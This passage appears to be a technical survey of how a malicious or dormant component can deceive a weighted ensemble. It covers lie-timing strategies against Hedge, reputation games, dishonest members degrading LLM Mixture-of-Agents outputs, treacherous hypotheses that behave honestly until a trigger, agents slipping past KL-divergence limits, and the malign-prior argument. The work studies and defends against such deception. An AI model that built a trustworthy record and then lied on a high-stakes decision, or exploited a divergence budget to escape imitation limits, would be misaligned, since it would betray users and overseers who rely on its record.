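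The forecaster, who does not know that either component is malicious, codes the answers as 0 and 1 and averages them by weight share. The loss is the distance between this average and the truth. After each round, the forecaster multiplies each wrong component's weight by a penalty factor ε between 0 and 1. This is Hedge with a learning rate of ln(1/ε). If the malicious component's share is p, there are four possible results.

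| Malicious component | Honest component | Ensemble's loss | Malicious component's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | p | Multiplied by ε |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Unchanged |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Unchanged |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − p | Divided by ε |

The odds change only when the components disagree. If both are wrong, both weights shrink by the same factor, so the malicious component loses no relative weight by lying in a round where the honest one also errs. But it has to choose its answer before seeing the honest component's, so it can only estimate how likely the honest one is to err.

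The honest component alone loses 1 − μ per round on average. The malicious component raises the ensemble's expected loss above this by μ × p when it lies, and lowers it by (1 − μ) × p when it tells the truth. If μ is 0.8 and the two components have equal weight, the expected loss is 0.6 after a lie and 0.1 after a true answer. Lying always does more harm in the current round, so the malicious component's only reason to tell the truth is to gain weight for later rounds.

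The attack depends heavily on knowing the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious component with no information about an arbitrary sequence of outcomes can do no better than toss a coin in every round. With the same numbers, tossing a coin would give an expected loss of 0.35 instead of 0.6.

### Lies planned in advance

Etesami and colleagues prove that always lying is close to the best plan for a malicious component that must commit to its whole sequence of truths and lies before the first round. The best plan causes more total loss than constant lying, but only by a fraction that shrinks towards zero, roughly as √(ln N / N) over N rounds. Under both plans, the average loss approaches 1 − μ.

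With ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the first lie that the honest component contradicts adds 1/2 to the ensemble's loss. The next ones add 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, as the liar's share falls. The series adds up to 1.26, so over 1,000 rounds with μ = 0.8 the ensemble loses about 201 on average, compared with 200 for the honest component alone.

Etesami and colleagues propose a mixed plan that can do slightly better. For μ = 0.8, it repeats one lie and four truths for the first half of the rounds and then lies for the rest. In the first half, the truths restore on average as much weight as the lies remove. This plan came very close to the optimum in their simulations of 10 to 26 rounds. Over longer runs it gains little more per round, because the plan is fixed and cannot be adjusted for the honest component's actual mistakes. The malicious component's share drifts towards 0 or 1 and then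 hardly moves, so one lie does about as much damage as four truths do good.

Neither a naive liar nor a sophisticated one can do much damage per round beyond the honest component's own mistakes. Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights are not very robust, since the naive liar can do nearly as much damage as the sophisticated one, but their numbers support a milder conclusion. The ensemble cannot, however, exploit a component that always lies. Reversing that component's answers would give the right answer every time, but multiplicative weights cannot do this because they never become negative.

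### Lies that respond to the weights

The malicious component can do lasting damage if it sees what happened in earlier rounds before deciding whether to lie. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that it can then keep the long-run average loss above 1 − μ, though never above 1 − μ².

Their strategy for the lower bound uses two values of the malicious component's share. It lies at the higher value, ρ, until the honest component contradicts it and its share falls to a lower value, g(ρ). It then tells the truth until the honest component makes a mistake, which brings its share back to ρ. The average loss is

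1 − μ + μ × (1 − μ) × (ρ − g(ρ)).

With μ = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the share moves between 1/2 and 1/3. It leaves 1/2 with probability 0.8 per round and leaves 1/3 with probability 0.2, so it spends 20% of the rounds at 1/2 and 80% at 1/3. The expected loss is 0.6 in rounds with a lie and 0.133 in the others, for an average of 0.227. The honest component alone would have an expected loss of 0.20, and the general ceiling, 1 − μ², is 0.36.

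The malicious component lies in 20% of the rounds, so it is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as the honest one. Their mistake counts never differ by more than one. A forecaster who compared their records would find nothing wrong, yet over 1,000 rounds the ensemble's total loss is about 227, while each component's is 200.

The extra loss arises because the component lies when its share is larger and repairs its record when its share is smaller. Each fall in its share from 1/2 to 1/3 adds an average of 1/2 to the ensemble's loss, and each recovery subtracts 1/3. The net gain of 1/6 takes 6.25 rounds on average, 1.25 of them lying and 5 telling the truth. With these weights, no single step in the share is larger than 1/6, so lying several times in a row before recovering cannot improve on this rate. The long-run maximum in this example is therefore 0.227, well below the ceiling. The formula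 gives 1 − μ² only if the gap ρ − g(ρ) is 1, which would require a single lie to take the malicious component from complete control to no influence. A very harsh penalty factor can come close to that if the starting weights are suitable.

The same reasoning shows why a malicious component gains almost nothing from a long honest period when all rounds count equally. Suppose it tells the truth until the honest component has made ten mistakes, then lies until their weights are equal again. The ensemble first loses about 8.7 less than the honest component would have, then about 9.2 more, so the malicious component adds only about 0.5 to the total loss.

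For a fixed number of rounds N, Etesami and colleagues calculate the best adaptive strategy by working backwards from the last round. The shares depend only on how many more mistakes one component has made than the other, so the calculation takes only on the order of N³ steps. In their simulations, the adaptive strategy's advantage over planned lies grew with the number of rounds.

They also simulated one malicious component among four honest ones, with equal starting weights. When all four honest components were right half the time, the result was very close to that of a two-component ensemble in which the malicious component started with 0.2 of the total weight. The match was worse when the honest components' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This is probably because the weights then move towards the most accurate honest component, so an average accuracy of 0.5 no longer represents the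 honest components as a group.

### Lowering the learning rate over time

At a fixed learning rate, the bound on Hedge's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With ε = 0.5 it allows an extra loss of about 0.087 per round, so the two-state strategy's 0.027 does not violate it. Bayraktar and colleagues propose a learning rate that falls over time. In round t it is

η(t) = √(8 ln 2 / t).

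This gives a rate of 0.235 in round 100 and 0.024 in round 10,000. If the weights are equal, a contradicted lie would reduce the malicious component's share from 0.5 to about 0.44 at the first rate and to 0.494 at the second. The component gains only from the difference between the share at which it lies and the share at which it recovers, so its gain per round trip shrinks towards zero as the rate falls.

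Over N rounds, the ensemble loses at most about 1.18 × √N + 0.3 more than the honest component, whatever the malicious one does. The average loss therefore approaches 1 − μ. The next table compares this guarantee with the two-state strategy's effect at ε = 0.5, for μ = 0.8.

| Rounds | Average loss under the two-state strategy, fixed rate | Highest possible average loss, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
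| 1,000 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| 10,000 | 0.227 | 0.212 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.227 | 0.201 |

The guarantee becomes better than the fixed rate's result after about 2,000 rounds. The regret theorem behind it covers a rule that recalculates each weight from the component's whole record, using the current value of the falling rate, as e^(−η(t) × total loss so far). Bayraktar and colleagues instead write the update as multiplying the old weight by e^(−η(t) × latest loss), and the guarantee does not hold for this version.

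The step-by-step rule permanently weights each mistake by the learning rate in the round when it occurred. That rate falls over time, so later mistakes count for much less than early ones. A malicious component could be accurate for 10,000 rounds and then keep its majority through about 5,600 consecutive lies. The ensemble's average loss over the whole period would be about 0.36, the same as the ceiling for a fixed rate. If the forecaster recalculated the weights from total losses, the majority would last only about 2,500 lies and the average loss would be about 0.20.

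### One round worth a hundred others

All these results count every round equally. If a user bets $1 on most forecasts and $100 on one, a malicious component that knows when the large bet will come can prepare for it.

With ε = 0.5, each mistake that the honest component makes and the malicious component avoids doubles the malicious component's odds. After ten such mistakes, which take about 50 rounds at μ = 0.8, its odds are 1,024 to 1 and its share is 99.9%. If it then lies in the $100 round, the ensemble's expected loss is $99.92, compared with $20 for the honest component alone. The malicious component could do most of this damage with a much shorter record.

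| Honest mistakes avoided | Rounds needed on average | Odds | Expected loss on the $100 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | $60.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 to 1 | $73.33 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 to 1 | $91.11 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 to 1 | $97.58 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,024 to 1 | $99.92 |

If the update ignores the size of the bet, the $100 lie halves the malicious component's odds, like any other contradicted lie. The two components return to equal weight after ten contradicted lies, including this one. That takes about 12 or 13 rounds of constant lying, because the honest component is also wrong in some of them.

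A bound on average loss cannot rule this out, because one round out of 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.001. Suppose the malicious component is accurate until the honest one has made ten mistakes, then lies in every later round, starting with the $100 round. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble's average loss, counting every round equally, is 0.202, which is lower than under the two-state strategy. But the user loses about $301, compared with $220 from following the honest component throughout.

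The falling learning rate does not help much here either. In round 51, when the rate is 0.33, a lead of ten mistakes still gives the malicious component odds of 27 to 1, and the expected loss is $97.

Scaling each loss by the size of the bet comes too late to affect the $100 round itself, and it would heavily penalize an honest mistake in such a round. If the honest component erred on a $100 bet that the malicious one got right, the malicious component's odds would be multiplied by 2^100. The malicious component could then tell a hundred contradicted lies in ordinary rounds before the honest one made up the loss.

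A forecaster who knows the bets in advance can choose the learning rate to suit them. For 999 bets of $1 and one of $100, with losses scaled by the bet, the rate that gives the lowest regret bound is about 0.022. Ten avoided mistakes then raise the malicious component's share to only 56%. The expected loss on the big bet is about $64, compared with $20 from following the honest component. The low rate protects the user from an early leader by making the ensemble learn very slowly from every component, including one that really is better.

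### An adviser of unknown loyalty

Economists have studied a similar problem in which the recipient of the forecasts knows the source may be dishonest. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser can demonstrate reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when the adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg conclude in *Reputation Pays* (1987) that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend until the opportunity to deceive is good enough.

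A two-round game shows how the stakes determine when an enemy deceives. In each round, an adviser who knows the answer to a yes-or-no question tells the receiver "yes" or "no". The receiver then states a probability and loses the squared error multiplied by the stake. The adviser has an 80% chance of being a friend, who always tells the truth, and a 20% chance of being an enemy, who wants the receiver to lose as much as possible. The first stake is 1, and both players know that the second is s. If the adviser lies in the first round, the receiver ignores the adviser in the second and states 50%, which loses a quarter of that round's stake.

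If the receiver expects even an enemy to tell the truth in the first round, it believes the first message completely. An enemy who lies in that round causes a loss of 1 then and 0.25 × s in the second round, where s is the second round's stake. If the enemy tells the truth first, the receiver is 80% confident in the second message, and lying then causes a loss of 0.64 × s. Waiting to lie is better for the enemy if s is more than about 2.56. When s is 5, for example, waiting causes a total loss of 3.2 instead of 2.25.

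In this case, friends and enemies both answer truthfully in the first round, so a true answer leaves the probability that the adviser is a friend at 80%. If the two stakes are equal, however, an enemy does best by lying in the first round about 83% of the time. A true answer then raises the receiver's confidence that the adviser is a friend to 96%, because most enemies would have lied. A true answer is therefore evidence of a friend only if an enemy would have had a reason to lie, but multiplicative weights treat it the same way in both cases.

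The receiver still benefits from listening. With a second stake of 5, following the adviser with 80% confidence gives an expected loss of 0.8 over the two rounds, compared with 1.5 from ignoring all advice. But if the adviser is an enemy, the loss is 3.2. The receiver could reduce this risk by dividing the large decision into five with a stake of 1 each. An enemy could then cause a loss of at most 2.25 over the six rounds, because the receiver would stop trusting it after the first lie. Where a decision cannot be divided, raising the stakes gradually gives an enemy more reason to lie while the stakes are still low.

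Another option is to make continued trust valuable to the adviser. Sobel uses this logic to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. In an example Salonen and Wiberg adapt from Kreps and Wilson, a board fills a post in each of five periods. It can choose a safe candidate worth 0.5 per period or an ambitious one worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The ambitious candidate has only a one-in-three chance of sharing the board's preferences, so in a single period the board would choose the safe one.

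Over five periods, the board can do better with the ambitious candidate. To keep the job, a disloyal candidate follows the preferred policy for the first three periods, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and never follows it in the last. The board's belief that the candidate is loyal stays at 1/3 during the first three periods and rises to 1/2 only if the candidate follows the policy in the fourth. The board is then indifferent between the two candidates for the final period. Its expected total is 4.17, compared with 2.5 from choosing the safe candidate every time.

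The board gains because the honest periods are valuable to it and the last period is worth no more than the others. The arrangement would be much less attractive if the final decision were worth a hundred ordinary ones. It also depends on the disloyal candidate wanting the job. By contrast, the malicious component in Etesami and colleagues' model has the sole objective of increasing the ensemble's loss, and influence is only a means to do that.

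In these examples, one lie or disloyal act reveals the adviser's type, which is unrealistic when honest advisers also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with noisy information about asset prices. The noise makes it harder for the public to tell whether an announcement was honest, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully exposed. The two-state strategy benefits from the same ambiguity because it lies no more often than the honest component makes mistakes.

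People are also easier to deceive than the theory of perfectly rational players predicts. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) describes games in which receivers played 20 rounds with a sender who was either a computer that always told the truth or a person who gained when the receiver lost. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other. In several variants of the game, about 25% of human senders told the truth in the first four rounds and then lied in the fifth, while the theory predicted between 8% and 18%. This tactic earned more than senders' other strategies, and most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

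Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that a dishonest sender lies half the time, whatever the stakes. If 20% of senders are honest computers, the odds that a given sender is one start at 1 to 4. Each true message doubles these odds, so after four true messages the receiver is 80% sure that the sender is honest. Multiplicative weights with ε = 0.5 would involve the same calculation, and both fail by counting four honest answers in small rounds as evidence about what the sender will do in the large one.

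### Dishonest members of language-model ensembles

Ensembles of language models also depend on their members' honesty, but many of them keep no record of performance. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested the Mixture of Agents design. Three models each answer a question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the second set and gives the ensemble's answer. The aggregator assigns no numerical weights and has no information about how reliable each member has been. A dishonest member that writes persuasively can therefore influence the output without first earning trust.

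On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, the ensemble had a length-corrected win rate of 49.2% when all seven models were honest. The rate fell to 37.9% when Wolf and colleagues instructed one of the three second-layer models to argue for the opposite conclusion. That removed the whole benefit of the ensemble, because the aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 38.1% on its own.

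The dishonest member in that test was the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Switching it from honest to dishonest lowered the win rate by 11.3 percentage points. The drop was 7.0 points when the member was the 8-billion-parameter version and 4.5 points when it was Mixtral 8x22B. The strongest model therefore did the most damage when dishonest, although damage did not rise steadily with size. An ensemble that gave more weight to stronger members would give that model even more influence.

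Wolf and colleagues also used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. They gave the honest members the correct answer and asked them to argue for it without stating it. The aggregator could not see the passage. A dishonest member was given a wrong answer to argue for, and in the stronger version of the attack it also argued against the right one. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles with different Llama 3.1 aggregators when all the other members could read the full passage.

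| Aggregator's parameters | All honest | One member supports a wrong answer | One member also attacks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

The dishonest member was less damaging to larger aggregators on this task, but on AlpacaEval the damage was about the same for aggregators of every size. The experiment tests which arguments the aggregator accepts. The honest ensembles' high accuracies do not measure reading ability, because their members already had the answers.

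The worst result came when Wolf and colleagues used Mixtral 8x22B as the aggregator and divided the passage among the members, so that no member saw all of it. One dishonest member in the second layer reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that Mixtral achieved without the passage or any advice. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points when they removed the dishonest member's contribution, so almost all of the drop came from its false arguments rather than from the loss of an honest reader for its part of the passage.

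Honest members sometimes limited the damage. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator and the full passage, three members that attacked the right answer reduced accuracy to 23% when placed in the first layer, but only to 64% when placed in the second. The second-layer members received honest answers before writing their own, which made their attacks less effective. When the researchers hid those answers, the attack did more damage the closer it was to the aggregator.

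These experiments measure how much a dishonest member can do in a single question. The ensemble keeps no record, so the experiments cannot test whether a member could benefit from being honest first. In a system like Liu and Etesami's, which adjusts language models' voting weights after each response, a member that always lied could lose most of its influence. But a member that answered ordinary questions well and lied only on an important one would have more influence on that question than it had at the start.

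Wolf and colleagues tested one defence that ignores past performance, so a long honest record would not protect a liar from it. It converts the second-layer answers into vectors that represent their meaning, divides them into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group before the aggregator reads the rest. In the divided-passage test, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. On AlpacaEval, it brought the win rate to 50.2%, slightly above the honest ensemble's 49.2%. But the filter would also discard a correct answer if only one member gave it, and it would keep the liars' answers if they formed the larger group.

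## Why a good record cannot rule out a later change of behaviour

Two components can have identical records even if one is honest and the other will change its behaviour after some trigger. No rule based only on past predictions can tell them apart before the trigger occurs. In a Bayesian mixture with a rich enough set of hypotheses, every honest hypothesis has many counterparts with the same record that will later behave differently. These counterparts usually have tiny weights and hardly affect the forecast, but they can matter a great deal when an optimizer searches for actions that the mixture does not rule out.

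### An honest hypothesis and its dormant copy

Cohen and colleagues study a mixture over all computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program, and its prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. For any program in this class and any event that has not yet happened, the class also contains a dormant hypothesis, which is a second program that checks for the event, runs the first program until the event happens, and then does something else.

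If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until the event, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If Δ = 20, the copy keeps at least 2^−20, or about one millionth, of the original's weight, however many observations come before the event.

Data from before the event cannot rule out the copy or raise its weight relative to the original's, because a long honest record raises both weights by the same factor. If the original had half the total weight, a copy 20 bits longer would have about one two-millionth of the total.

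If the original gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened at the trigger event and the copy gave 0.001, the copy's weight relative to the original falls 900-fold. Copies with other triggers are unaffected, and simple triggers, such as round numbers, do not run out quickly. Writing down an arbitrary number near a million takes about 20 bits, and one near a trillion takes about 40, but "ten to the twelfth" is hardly longer than "ten to the sixth". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

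In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour. Without using a mixture, they derive bounds on what the agent might do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what can be predicted from behaviour alone.

### What a dormant hypothesis needs to take control

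To overtake the honest hypotheses, a dormant one needs a shorter description than theirs, better predictions, or a class that lacks its honest version.

The programming language partly determines whether a model that later changes its behaviour can have a shorter description than one that does not. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the word "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The grue hypothesis looks more complicated because it includes a switch, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that it is simpler in a language that has "grue" as a basic word.

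*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to programs. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and a second loop. On a machine with unusual enough basic operations, the second program would be shorter. Switching machines can change the difference in length by only a limited number of bits, because each machine can run a translator for the other, but that number could easily exceed 20.

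Forecasts from different machines converge as data accumulate, but the theorem does not establish when. Two hypotheses that have agreed so far keep their initial relative odds, which depend on the machine. Neth adds that computable approximations, which are all a real system could use, do not always converge.

A harder case is a dormant hypothesis that is not simply an honest one with a switch added. Michael Cohen, who led the work on dormant copies, discussed it with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Cohen argued that a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to deviate from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program, because a short program can generate a long one and run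 it. The honest predictor might be the long one. If the models were a trillion bits long, Christiano would not be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more, which would give the treacherous model prior odds of about 10^30 to 1.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about neural networks trained to imitate people. Suppose a network contains a part that imitates people and a scheming part that controls whether the imitation is passed on. During training, the scheming part is useful only when it passes the imitation on. A constant could do that equally well, so any ordinary preference for simplicity should replace the scheming part with a constant. This argument is convincing if the two parts are separate. It is weaker against Christiano's example, in which the shorter program produces the honest predictor, though neither side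 has measured the program lengths.

A dormant hypothesis can gain weight relative to mediocre rivals by predicting better than they do, but it cannot reliably gain on the true process this way. If the true process is in the class, the probability that the data ever multiply a rival's odds against it by k or more is at most 1/k. A rival that starts 20 bits behind the true process therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever matching its weight.

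However, the truth may start far behind if it takes many bits to write down. A comment in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a treacherous model that begins with a better prior than the mixture's and so infers the truth faster. For example, the truth might take 1,000 bits to write down, while a treacherous program that learns it from data takes 300. If that program loses 400 bits more than the truth while learning, it still ends 300 bits ahead of the truth. But an honest version of the same program that was 20 bits shorter would end 320 bits ahead. Fast learning therefore helps a dormant hypothesis only if its honest version is longer or missing.

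The class of all computable hypotheses includes an honest version of every dormant component, but practical ensembles are much smaller and may not. Suppose a dormant component answers 90% of questions correctly, every honest one answers 80% correctly, and each mistake halves a component's weight. The dormant component gains an average of 0.1 bits per round on each honest one, so it makes up a 20-bit deficit in about 200 rounds. An operator can prevent this by adding honest components that are equally accurate, but needs some way other than the record to tell which components are honest.

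### How an optimizer can exploit a small share

A dormant copy with one millionth of the weight changes the forecast by about one part in a million when its trigger occurs. A user who bets $1 million in proportion to the forecast loses about a dollar because of the copy. A system that draws its actions at random from the mixture follows the copy about once in a million draws.

The danger is greater if another system uses the mixture as a safety limit. Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this penalty as a usual part of training on human feedback, and notes that training on verifiable rewards follows different practices.

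The penalty is usually the KL divergence of the agent's new policy (its rule for choosing actions) from the imitator. If the imitator gives a sequence of actions a probability of 2^−20 and the new policy always takes that sequence, the divergence is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. The agent incurs this penalty once, so over 1,000 actions it averages only 0.02 bits per action.

Training an imitator makes a different divergence small, that of the trusted person from the imitator. If the person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, this divergence is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

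Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 combines this with dormant copies. The copies all have the same trigger and the same later behaviour, which is to pursue the optimizer's reward. Let U be the function that defines the reward, E an event that has just happened for the first time, and v any level of expected reward below the highest achievable. The theorem says that some policy has an expected reward above v and, for the rest of its life, a divergence from the imitator of less than

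Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits.

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and ξ is the probability the mixture gave to the whole history so far. The constant d covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The proof adds up the weights of the copies of all the hypotheses, which together make up at least 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight.

The formula does not depend on how the trusted people would behave, or directly on the amount of training data. More data can only make the next unprecedented event more complicated to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. An agent can also imitate people until such an event occurs, saving its whole divergence budget for afterwards.

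The theorem is about a mixture over all computable hypotheses, which no computer can run. It proves that a high-reward policy exists, but a real agent would have to find it. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy is harmful, and support this with earlier work on badly specified rewards. The agent can use the policy only if its budget is at least as large as the policy's divergence. A search procedure and a reward function would probably take hundreds of bits to write in an ordinary programming language, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about a budget of 20 bits.

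They propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. They do not recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability the new policy has moved, because a limit on that distance would let an agent move some probability to an action that even a perfect imitator never takes. A limit on KL divergence forbids this.

Hypotheses that a good record cannot rule out can also make an agent cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to new schemes. For example, if hypotheses with one millionth of the total weight predict −L after a new action, and L is above about a million, the expected loss exceeds any possible gain in a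 single reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded, as judged by a small sentiment classifier. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

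The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over a whole conversation. The researchers built this limit into the network because the usual fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain an agent that had found a high-reward strategy or was so strong that the agent never started to learn. They ran three experiments with the larger limit and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others did.

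The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many more of them fit into a conversation. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more turns.

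When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, the proportion of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, yet the teacher was no more like the original. A per-token limit that looks strict can therefore still allow a lasting change. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7%.

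A budget of 10 nats is enough to always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, and conclude that simple behaviour is more likely from Mixtral than from people. This is a judgement about the training data, which they did not measure. A web document that contains several blank turns may also realistically continue with more of them.

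The experiment has no trigger and does not test for a dormant hypothesis inside Mixtral. It also does not test whether policies become simple because they maximise reward, which the theorem depends on, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Cohen and colleagues accept this and say that both the base model and the training are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They did find that an optimizer can turn an imitator's small probability for a simple behaviour into a policy that behaves that way most of the time.

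### Selecting beliefs with imperfect tests

A test score can also hide harmful behaviour that is already present. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates developers repeatedly building new models from earlier ones. Models with higher test scores are more likely to have descendants, which inherit their beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on test scores and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value.

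In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

Deceptive beliefs make up 25% of all beliefs when there is no correlation and about 10% at ρ = 0.8. But at 0.8, they still make up about 20% of the beliefs that raise the score. Eicher reports that the deceptive beliefs that become permanent in the population still vary at this correlation. The final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 34.7% at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 1. Selecting more strongly for test scores sped up the process but hardly changed the outcome.

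Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, with deceptive beliefs scoring as well on average as benign ones. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because the 31.8% also includes harmful beliefs from the neutral cluster, some of which were there from the start.

Several remedies had mixed results. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value. Gradually improving the evaluators, so that scores tracked true value more closely, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation, which randomly replaces some inherited beliefs, worked best. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did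 not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

The beliefs in this model have fixed effects that do not change under testing, so a better evaluator can detect a harmful belief from its current effects. A dormant hypothesis has no harmful effects until its trigger occurs. Unless the test includes the trigger, even a perfect score-based evaluator would give it the same score as the honest hypothesis it copies.

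## The argument that agents could control the universal prior

A dormant copy of an honest program needs extra instructions that specify when to stop predicting honestly. In 2016 Paul Christiano described programs that could do without them. A short program can simulate a universe in which agents may evolve. Those agents could decide to predict someone else's data accurately and later to mislead that person. If such programs are shorter than the ones that describe the real source of the data, they hold most of the weight in a mixture over all programs. Christiano called a prior with this property malign.

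### The universal prior

The mixture he had in mind uses Solomonoff's universal prior. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. A program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over every program whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add bits to a shorter program already counted. Solomonoff induction uses this prior to predict. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1) / M(x). If the only programs that fit the data 0101 were a 10-bit one that continues with 0 and a 14-bit one that continues with 1, the odds of a 0 would be 16 to 1.

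The sum takes no account of running time. A program that runs for 10^100 steps can be shorter than one that stops after an arbitrary twenty-digit number of steps, because 10^100 takes fewer characters to write.

No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general method can identify them all. Sterkenburg explains that a computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But the predictions are ratios of such numbers, so a better approximation of M(x) can give a worse prediction. No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, as the universal prior can. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which the predictor gave each bit a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the pattern.

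### Christiano's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which agents evolve and come to control much of what happens.
2. The agents work out their own physics, find that a short program could produce it, and infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior.
3. They identify the parts of their universe that a short program would be most likely to read out as its output, and the people elsewhere who use the universal prior for important decisions.
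4. They make those parts of their universe spell out the data that these people are observing. Their program keeps its weight while less accurate ones lose theirs.
5. When a prediction matters enough, they distort it to bring about the decision they prefer.

Christiano expected some agents to stop at the fourth step and go on predicting accurately. He thought that Turing machines (simple idealised computers) with only two to four internal states could probably produce universes hospitable to life. Among programs that do anything interesting, he put the agents' share of the prior above one in a million or one in a billion, which is 20 to 30 bits. If only one civilisation in 1,000 tried to influence the prior, that would lower their share by another 10 bits. He concluded that agents probably make up the largest part of the prior wherever someone uses it for a meaningful decision.

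### How many bits the agents need

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have needed between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts from 6 bytes and adds 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, for a total of about 16. To allow for error, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

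Sixteen bytes is 128 bits, or a prior weight of one in 3 × 10^38. Christiano's share of one in a billion covers all such universes together and leaves out uninteresting programs, so the two figures are estimates of different things, but they are nearly 100 bits apart. Xu's allowance of an 8-by-8 block of cells for the starting pattern is also a guess, because nobody has shown that a block of that size can give rise to intelligent life.

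The agents' program only has to be short compared with other programs that predict the data equally well. Xu estimates that the observations of someone making an important decision with the universal prior contain at least a million bytes of information. A commenter objected that the agents compete with the true explanation of the data, which should be much shorter than the data. Xu replied that the estimate is already for the shortest description. If so, describing the agents' universe takes up very little of that length, and the comparison depends on how each program gets from its universe to the data.

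Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. The table compares a program that simulates our universe and reads the camera with one that simulates a universe of agents. The lengths of the output rules come from an illustration by Christiano, and the other numbers are invented.

| Part of the description | Program that reads the camera | Program with agents |
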